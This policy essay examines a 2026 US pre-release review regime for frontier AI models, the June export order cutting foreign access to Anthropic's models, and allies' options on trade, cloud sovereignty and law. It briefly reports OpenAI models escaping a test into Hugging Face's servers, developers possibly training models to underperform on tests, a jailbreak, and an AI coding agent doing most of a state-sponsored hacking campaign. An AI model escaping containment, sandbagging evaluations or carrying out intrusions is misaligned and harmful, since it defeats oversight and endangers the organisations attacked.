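The government had already used a security label against Anthropic in February, when it blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk" over limits on military use. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Brennan Center adds that the June order led people to ask whether the same dispute was behind it, and that allies of the administration denied that it was.

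The quarrel also affected CAISI, the office that does the testing. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

The treatment of OpenAI is evidence on the other side, because the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic order even though OpenAI was not part of the Pentagon dispute. Someone might reasonably decide that fear of hacking was the main reason for the June order and still not be sure. As the bank example shows, that much doubt is enough to weaken a warning considerably.

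### The suit over the unpublished framework

On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes authoritarian government, sued four federal agencies for the text of the review framework, which it had requested in August under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the public cannot tell whether decisions about access are based on the public interest or whether "certain parties (or countries)" get special treatment through influence or favouritism.

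The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

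Another 28 records were messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that named the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They support the July press report that the government was deciding who got models early. The government also wrote that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Apparently the developers proposed names and officials cleared some or all of them. A foreign bank that isn't among the cleared partners cannot tell whether the developer never proposed it or officials rejected it.

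Foreign governments know even less about their own position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as partners.

Londoño (2026) points out in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secrecy undermines decisions to clear a model as well as decisions to block one. When officials won't discuss a model they approved, people can suspect that the developer had political friends or that the evaluators missed a serious flaw. A company that has trouble with a cleared model also can't tell whether the problem is the model or how its own staff set it up.

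### Why officials keep the review secret

Some secrecy makes a review more accurate. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. Disclosing the tests could also show attackers which weaknesses the government was looking for. Even Londoño accepts that evaluators should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

In the October letter, officials wrote that disclosure could do grave damage to national security. They also cited confidential business information, the president's communications and legal advice. There is also a practical argument for hiding the partners' names, because a list of organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool would show thieves where to look for it.

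A less flattering explanation, from a Semafor columnist, is that the government's tests are so immature that it has little to hide yet. If that is right, the silence does not imply bad faith, but a clearance should not carry much weight.

These reasons justify withholding test questions and partners' names much better than they justify withholding seven pages of rules. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking method. A White House official seemed to agree in August, telling reporters that the administration did not have to broadcast things just because they were unclassified. Yet in October the government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which the Department of Justice explains using the rules for classified information. The government may have classified the framework in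 the meantime, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely.

People other than Trump's opponents have also objected. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, filed his own request and called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

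### Security claims in trade law

Trade officials have dealt for decades with security claims that outsiders cannot easily check. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government may break its trade commitments to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or another emergency in international relations. Governments mostly used this exception sparingly, since abusing it would invite others to do the same. Some claims were still odd. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports on the ground that it would need its own footwear industry in an emergency.

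A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia answered that only Russia could judge its security needs, and the United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

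The panel disagreed, holding that panels can decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. It also held that the government must act in good faith and choose a measure that could plausibly protect the interest it names. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the government has to explain. Russia won anyway, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. Other countries could then accept that the exception covered Russia's restrictions without relying on Russia's own claim.

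Three years later, the United States lost its own case, over tariffs it had justified on national security grounds. Trump had imposed them in March 2018, at 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. His defence secretary, James Mattis, agreed that unfair trade threatened security, but had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American production of either metal. Trump wrote on Twitter that Canada and Mexico would escape the tariffs only if they signed a new trade agreement.

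Allies did not believe the security claim. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called it insulting. The EU and several other governments treated the tariffs as ordinary protection for American steelmakers and retaliated within months, long before the WTO ruled. In December 2022, WTO panels found that no emergency had been serious enough to justify the tariffs. The American government replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs.

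Allies did not dismiss everything Washington said about security. A few weeks after the steel rulings, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China, though only after considerable American pressure. Allies evidently judge such claims one at a time, and the steel claim was easy to reject because the president had publicly said what he wanted in return. A single public statement like that about a frontier model would probably damage credibility more than months of silence about the framework.

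### Tests that others can repeat

A defender of the government could rightly answer that a safety decision with a bad motive can still be sound. If a model can break into a bank, it can do so whether officials blocked it to protect banks or to win a tariff cut. Outsiders need to consider officials' motives only when there is no way to check their evidence.

The invented example shows how much checking helps. Suppose officials hold back 30% of passing models and an independent laboratory then repeats the official test on every blocked model. If it gets the same results, mistakes included, only the 1,350 models that really failed the first time will fail the retest. A model that fails the retest is dangerous with probability 0.67, the same as before any bargaining. If the laboratory instead uses an equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the official test's, the probability rises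 to 0.85, because only 5% of the safe models on the blocked list will fail it.

Anthropic did something like this after the June order by running the same tasks on weaker models. The result weakened the government's case, but Anthropic chose the comparison and had an obvious interest in the answer.

A joint test by agencies of different governments is harder to dismiss. Britain's AI Security Institute would gain little by helping Washington win a tariff cut from a third country, so its agreement that a model was dangerous would make that finding more credible. Its joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3 showed that agencies can publish scores and the limits of their tests without publishing a working attack.

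Evaluators have been open even about a real break-in. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Protect Democracy's lawyers note that OpenAI and the investigators both published detailed reports within about six weeks, and that the investigators worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions.

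The American review has no outside check of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, so that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. These centres could catch technical errors, but they would do less to settle doubts about motive, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which Anthropic fought.

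Officials can also misuse a sound test by having experts confirm a real jailbreak in one developer's model while ignoring an equally bad one in a competitor's. A threshold fixed in advance for every developer would make this harder. In a U.S. Senate letter of 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, how it would treat developers with comparable models consistently, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June, but warned that even a justified intervention can do harm if its standards are opaque.

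Tests of a model can't explain why one country's banks get it before another's, because that decision is about the users. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The partners' names could stay secret, and a bank that met the criteria could cite them when asking why officials had turned it down.

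## Whether allies will accept safety review they do not control

Even if American reviewers published all their test results, the US government would still decide who gets a model. An ally that buys American AI therefore has to weigh the safety it gains from the review against the chance that American officials will use access to the models to coerce it.

### When accepting is worth it

Suppose an ally gains S in safety by relying on another country's review. There is a chance p that the reviewing country will use access as leverage. If it does, the ally loses L, either by making a concession or by going without the model. The ally's best alternative, such as testing models itself or using models from elsewhere, is worth O. The ally should accept the review if

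S − pL > O, which is the same as p < (S − O) ÷ L.

With the invented values S = 10, L = 40 and O = 2, the limit on p is (10 − 2) ÷ 40 = 0.2. If p is 0.1, accepting is worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the alternative's 2, but if p is 0.3, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and the ally should refuse. Because a cut-off would do much more harm than the review does good, even a fairly small chance of leverage is enough to make refusal the better choice.

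Better alternatives lower the limit. If O rises to 6, the ally should refuse once p passes 0.1. But an ally can also keep an alternative in reserve while still using American models, which makes a cut-off less harmful. If the reserve halves L, the limit goes back up to 0.2.

| Situation | S | L | O | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Better alternative | 10 | 40 | 6 | 0.10 |
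| Better alternative that also halves the loss | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Ally doubts the review's findings | 6 | 40 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Going without American models does harm | 10 | 40 | −10 | 0.50 |

An ally that expects bargaining is less likely to accept the review, because it will raise its estimate of p and also put less faith in the review's findings, which lowers S. Continued use of American models is poor evidence of trust, since an ally with bad alternatives will stay even if it thinks there is a 40% chance of being coerced, as the last row shows.

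### Europe's plans and the June shutdown

The EU made its most ambitious attempt to improve its alternatives on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) outlines two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with plans for open-source software and for AI in the energy system. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals and energy grids running.

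The idea for the Cloud and AI Development Act came from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Europeans also had earlier reasons to fear being cut off. Meyers (2026) points out in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials had left judges without electronic payments and other services.

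Under the proposed Act, each EU government would assess how badly a foreign order or foreign surveillance could disrupt its use of cloud computing. It would then assign each public activity one of four assurance levels. At the basic level, the provider must process and store the data in the EU. Higher levels, for areas such as defence, require increasing independence from foreign control. Meyers expects the United States to count as a "trusted" country, so American companies could still qualify for at least some levels. The Commission estimates that non-EU providers would lose access to 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts.

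That is a small part of the market. EU governments have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the large American cloud companies, while the Commission's recent purchase of "sovereign" cloud services was worth €180 million. During that purchase, the Commission found that no European provider could meet its strictest requirement, which ruled out any hardware under non-European control. American companies have more money and experience to draw on for compliance, so Meyers thinks they may meet most of the new rules more easily than smaller European companies.

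Critics who want more independence are also disappointed. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help governments build an open European alternative. The large sums in the package are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

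The Act would not have kept Fable 5 running either. It deals with who runs the computers, but the Commerce Department's order applied to the company that made the model. Customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else. A European cloud company reselling Fable 5 would have lost it too.

The shutdown nevertheless strengthened the political case for the package. *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic think tank, describes the order as reinforcing a European belief that the United States is unreliable. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reports that the European Parliament debated the package on 16 June, four days after the order, and that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told members that Europe had to secure its digital independence.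 Members were still pressing for the Act in November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported, but it had not become law. GMF expects many of the package's provisions to take effect only after Trump has left office.

Besides preparing to cooperate with Canada, Europeans have their own defence ventures. The German military AI company Helsing and the French developer Mistral agreed in February 2025 to work together, and Mistral had a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry by January 2026. These ventures give European armies alternative suppliers, but they predate the shutdown, so it cannot have caused them.

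### Distrust and sales

Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, expects the shutdown to damage American exports. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, written for the Brookings Institution, Kerry (2026) argues that the administration wants the world to adopt American AI but refused its most advanced models to every foreigner. Virkkunen called the cut-off another wake-up call. Some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 projects to develop AI under national control, and Kerry thinks the order gave all of them a stronger reason to continue.

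Kerry was running the Commerce Department in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance of international email. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The June order had a similar effect, since it treated a model as safe for Americans but too dangerous for Canadians. Obama later declassified many documents, appointed independent experts and added safeguards for foreigners. But Europeans remained distrustful, and the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

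Europeans moved heavily to American clouds in the decade after Snowden, while their courts and politicians were complaining about American surveillance. European cloud companies more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their share halved by 2022 and has stayed level since, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google gained the most. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have only 2% of the market.

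American sales might have grown faster without the scandal, so these figures do not show that it was harmless. They suggest that damage from the June order would appear in European law and public contracts well before it appeared in American revenue. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, European companies and public bodies were turning more to local cloud providers, but that the three American companies still dominated the market.

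### Why most countries cannot train a frontier model

If an ally could train its own frontier model, O would be high and American review would matter much less to it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines this option and reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The top 50 general-purpose models in the index it cites all come from those two countries.

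The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 newer chips at one site.

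A small country also cannot buy the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how. It would have to compete with the richest companies in the world for research staff, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs.

The cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so matching the leaders' model from a year ago takes 2.8 times less computing power than they used. That model also cost them 3.5 times less than their current one. At these rates, a country willing to stay a year behind would pay about a tenth of what the leaders pay for a training run, or $100 million instead of $1 billion. Many countries could afford that, at least for one year, though the figure leaves out staff and failed experiments. But the best open-weight models are less than a year behind and free to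 download, so a country that trained its own would usually pay more for a worse model.

National AI programmes have mostly come to depend on the United States in new ways. About 70% of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Those limits are related to risk if they keep chips or models from leaking, unlike the investment in American data centres that the Emirates also promised.

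Many projects meant to give countries control over their own AI are thus also American exports. Even if Kerry is right that the shutdown made governments spend more on independence, American companies might still receive much of the money.

### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should give up on training frontier models and instead combine several cheaper protections. The costs below are their rough estimates in US dollars.

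| Layer | Estimated cost | Effect on the ally's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access | None given | Lowers p |
| Running models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Lowers L, raises O |
| Adapting open-weight models | Under 10 million per model | Lowers L, raises O |
| Pooled regional computing | Shared among members | Raises O |
| Testing skills and trained staff | Tens of millions a year | Raises O |
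| Basic cyber defence | None given | Lowers L |

One option is for allied governments, alone or in groups, to negotiate access guarantees. These would include published criteria, notice before any restriction, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks the agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to agreements on energy supply. The EU has asked for guarantees but has not received them. Even a signed guarantee might not reassure an ally much, since Woodward and Rogoyski write that such assurances are never fully credible. It would still help if breaking it carried a penalty for Washington, such as compensation or the loss of a matching European promise.

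A government can run models for its ministries, power grid and hospitals on computers in its own territory, where a foreign government's order cannot shut them off. Developers do not sell most closed frontier models in this form, so the government would usually have to use an open-weight model or persuade a developer to license a copy.

Companies should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, and practise switching to it. The United States might restrict this option too. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged officials not to cut American developers off from them. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. An ally should therefore store the weights itself and own enough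 hardware to run them, because it could lose access to a download site as suddenly as to an American model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 still lags the closed American models, with the largest gap in hacking.

Small countries can share a supercomputer that none of them could afford alone, as EU members do through the EuroHPC programme. Countries sharing one would need to agree beforehand who gets computing time in an emergency, or they would only replace dependence on Washington with dependence on a neighbour.

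A country with its own evaluators can judge whether a foreign model is dangerous without relying on another government's verdict. It also needs engineers to run a fallback, who can move abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend teaching AI skills in schools and universities and giving graduates reasons to stay.

In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Attackers in campaigns like this still got in through familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Fixing these protects a hospital whether or not it has access to Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection today from spending money on these basic defences than from spending the same amount on training a model.

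Britain already does much of this. It is expanding its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, investing in domestic AI companies and funding one of the world's most experienced testing institutes. British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because it cannot buy a promise of continued access on its own.

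Supporters of a European rival to OpenAI cite the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and a navigation system, unlike frontier AI, can remain useful without spending that grows severalfold every year. Most European phones now use GPS and Galileo together. Galileo is therefore a better model for a fallback than for a European rival to OpenAI.

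Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and they see the new pre-release review as a sign that this one will last. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode, and sceptics could answer that June was an aberration and that Washington soon restored access. Even so, following most of their advice would be a small burden compared with the potential loss, and it would also help allies cope if an American developer went bankrupt or raised its prices.

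### Mutual dependence

An ally can also lower p by making sure Washington would lose something if it cut off access. This is the approach in *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, a Truth on the Market post from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre. It argues that the Cloud and AI Development Act would not have helped on 12 June and that Europe should remove legal barriers and build a lot of computing capacity on its own territory. Doing so would give Europe something to bargain with when it negotiates for frontier models it cannot build soon, and would let it run "good enough" AI for the many jobs that don't need the newest model.

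The bargaining part of the argument works only if American companies need the capacity. They might, given the White House's doubts in April about Anthropic's computing power. If American developers ran a large share of their business from data centres in France or Finland, a cut-off would put that business at risk. But these data centres would still use American chips, and if American companies also owned them, Europe would have to be willing to seize or close them to have any leverage.

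Meyers wants Europe to gain leverage by becoming indispensable in other parts of the technology supply chain. Europe's dependence is mostly one-sided, so an antagonistic American administration has little reason to consider how Europeans would respond. The Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines are an exception, but withholding them would hurt American AI companies only gradually, so this kind of leverage is more useful for deterring a long cut-off than for ending one quickly.

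Mutual dependence also has a drawback that ICLE's summary does not discuss. If each side can hurt the other, a dispute over steel or digital taxes can spread to chips and models, and may affect the work of safety agencies on both sides. An ally that wants reliable safety review would do better to use its leverage to obtain clear rules on access than to keep it for general bargaining.

### Rejecting American control without rejecting review

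Allies rarely objected to testing dangerous models when they responded to the June shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski report that French President Emmanuel Macron objected that month to relying on AI that another country could turn off from one day to the next. Five months later he hosted a meeting at which governments and developers promised more testing. Virkkunen has also taken both positions. She called the shutdown a wake-up call, and by September she was working on a European framework for testing models before release.

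An ally can rely on American test results and still refuse to let American officials decide whether its hospitals get a model. A safety review produces findings about a model, and it may also determine who can use it. The findings carry little risk of later pressure, because an agency cannot take them back once it has published them.

Joint testing separates the two jobs in practice. When British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 together, each side could check the other's work. Both countries' testing bodies belong to a network that ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, started in November 2024. Members have since jointly tested AI agents in several languages, covering hacking, fraud and leaks of sensitive data. Kerry wants Washington to conduct safety reviews through this network, including those of the most advanced models.

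Joint reviews would make it harder for an official to invent a safety reason for withholding a model, because evaluators in other countries would have seen the results. But they would not oblige the official to release it. Even if British and American evaluators agreed that Fable 5 was safe, the Commerce Department could still require a licence to export it. Joint testing also needs access to unreleased models, and a developer or its government can refuse that access.

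Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration from Macron's meeting on 9 November, is the most recent attempt to build on this work. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they name the testing network as a way to make results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, use independent evaluators, and improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control.

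The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but the later one leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

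*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and Germany, South Korea and the EU as a body are missing from both lists. The declaration sets no shared limits on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

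The list of signatories is still good evidence of what allies want. Canada and France had strong reasons to resent American pressure, and both asked for stricter evaluation. Japan and Britain, which work closely with Washington, joined them. If the shutdown had turned allies against safety review itself, some of these governments would presumably have declined to sign or insisted on a weaker text.

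The declaration does much less to address control. Its signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but it doesn't guarantee anyone continued access to a model or require notice before a government withdraws one. Anthropic's signature would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Anthropic was obeying a government that has not signed.

The text also leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", so each country keeps its own review. An ally then doesn't have to rely entirely on Washington, but a developer could face a dozen sets of tests, and small countries could wait the longest. Standard formats would let an evaluator in Ottawa use a result from London without repeating the work. Medicine regulators already use each other's factory inspections.

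## Whether law can keep safety review apart from trade bargaining

An ally that relies on an American safety review also relies on American law to limit how officials use it. In June 2026 the law hardly slowed the Commerce Department, which cut off every foreign user of two models with one letter. Better statutes could make it harder for officials to demand a concession in return for lifting a restriction, but several proposed reforms would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly.

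### The provisions behind the June letter

Because the June order was an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department did not have to publish a rule first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department keeps such letters private and often follows them with a broader public restriction.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in it. One is the regulation on military-intelligence users in hostile countries, though Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models had. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits a broad order better,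 but it applies only to exports, and it is unclear whether giving a foreigner access to a model over the internet counts as an export.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. A model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, are the easiest to treat as an export because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. A model's answers could also count as technology, since export rules define that as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers might help a user build a hacking tool. Access to the running model, which the June order restricted, is the hardest to treat as an export.

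The Harvard post casts more doubt on whether access to a model counts as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, someone exports to a foreigner inside the United States only by "releasing" technology or source code to them. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

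Commerce could reply that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard post, this argument would probably fail because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 one either.

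These lawyers disagree less than they seem to. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter became public and already doubted that remote use is an export. Just Security, which had not seen the letter either, assumed that Commerce was relying on its power over weapons of mass destruction. Both accepted the letter as an established tool but worried about how widely Commerce had used it. The Harvard post, which could check the letter's citations, also says that access to the weights is probably a release, and the serious doubt is about access by ordinary customers.

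Congress could make clear that export controls cover foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover it. If the bill became law without other changes, Commerce could defend its next order more easily but would face no new limits on its reasons for issuing one.

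A lawsuit filed on 23 June by Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, might have settled the question. The suit invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it takes a step of great economic or political importance (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). But Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and judges usually dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force. Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

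### Foreign policy as a lawful purpose

Even a clear ruling that model access is an export would not have separated safety review from bargaining. The Export Control Reform Act allows controls for national security and controls necessary "to further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". An official who lifted a restriction in return for an ally's defence spending, or perhaps a trade concession, could claim to be furthering foreign policy. Officials must consider the effect on the American economy and restrict no more than necessary, but the Act does not expressly forbid them from accepting an unrelated concession.

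Congress also exempted export control decisions from the court review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue a federal agency they think has acted arbitrarily. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, though it will rarely win. In 2022 a federal appeals court heard such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a restricted list over alleged forced labour. The judges required Changji Esquel to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition, and found that the company probably could not.

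Constitutional claims are more likely to succeed. In 2014 the same court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A developer would first have to show that it had something the Constitution protects, such as a property right. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) therefore advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

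Even a clear prohibition may not help if nobody wants to enforce it. The Export Control Reform Act bans fees for processing licence applications, yet in 2025 the administration asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue from chips sold under licence to China. Whether or not that counted as a fee, the companies wanted the licences and had little reason to sue. A developer in a similar position might rather accept a deal between Washington and an ally than spend a year in court. Current law therefore does little to prevent bargaining over model access.

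### What each remedy would stop

The remedies that people have proposed would block different kinds of bargaining, and some would make the public less safe.

| Remedy | Bargaining it would hinder | What officials could still do | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouring one of two equally secure allies | Interpret a vague criterion selectively | Developers may train models to stay under a threshold |
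| Independent evaluator | Inventing or exaggerating a danger | Release a dangerous model for a concession | Low, if the evaluator has enough staff and access |
| Written findings | Keeping a restriction after the developer fixes the flaw | Bargain before writing the finding | Attackers may learn from a careless text |
| Time limits | Holding a model back during long talks | Renew the order | A model may return before it is fixed |
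| Judicial review | Restrictions without evidence | Settle before a judge rules | Delay, if a judge must approve the order first |
| Congressional override | Large, visible abuses | Rely on a presidential veto | Lobbying may free a dangerous model |
| Graduated restrictions | Threatening a shutdown over a small flaw | Apply mild pressure more often | A partial measure may fail |
| Guaranteed allied access | Excluding one ally | Delay models that the guarantee omits | An exempt user may misuse or leak the model |

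Published criteria could make the review fairer and more likely to improve safety. Lawfare warned that an arbitrary process with unknown standards was unlikely to bring reliable safety benefits, partly because developers cannot prepare for it.

An independent evaluator would stop an official from trading away a justified restriction only if the official needed the evaluator's agreement to lift it. Most proposals focus on the opposite problem, restrictions imposed without good evidence. In past trade disputes, though, American officials relaxed existing restrictions more often than they invented new ones.

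Written findings seem to offer the most protection for the least burden. If an official has to name the flaw and state what would fix it, an ally can tell when a restriction no longer has a safety reason. The public version could leave out technical details that an attacker would need.

Congress has a poor record of overriding presidents on emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress had to replace that vote with a resolution that the president can veto. Trump vetoed such a resolution in 2019 and kept his emergency on the Mexican border in force. Congress could instead make restrictions lapse unless it votes to keep them, but then a good restriction might end because the Senate didn't vote in time.

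Nick Reiners's proposal to guarantee Europeans access to American AI addresses allied fears most directly. An absolute guarantee would be dangerous, since an allied company can be hacked too. A promise of equal treatment would be easier to keep. Officials could restrict a model in an emergency, but they could not treat a French hospital worse than an American one with the same security. This promise would rule out an order aimed only at foreigners, such as the one in June.

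### Rasser's alternative to a shutdown

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, combines most of these remedies in one proposal. Congress would create an agency to review frontier models and give it a narrow emergency power. He insists on both because officials would turn to unsuitable laws if the agency lacked that power, and nobody would check the restrictions they imposed if there were no agency to evaluate the models.

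Each model would normally get a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. The response to any problem would depend on its severity:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Narrower access and more detailed logging |
| A dangerous capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required fixes |
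| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, the jailbreak would have led to a patch and monitoring. A shutdown would have required officials to justify putting it in the most serious category.

For a credible and acute threat, the agency could conduct a 72-hour review, then issue a temporary order and a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against what it already knew from the earlier review, rather than retesting the whole model.

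The 30-day deadline in Rasser's plan is too long to prevent much bargaining. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Lutnick was at dinner with G7 governments on the third day. Under the plan, he could have had the same conversation while the temporary order was in force. The earlier check and the milder responses would have done more than the deadline to protect allies.

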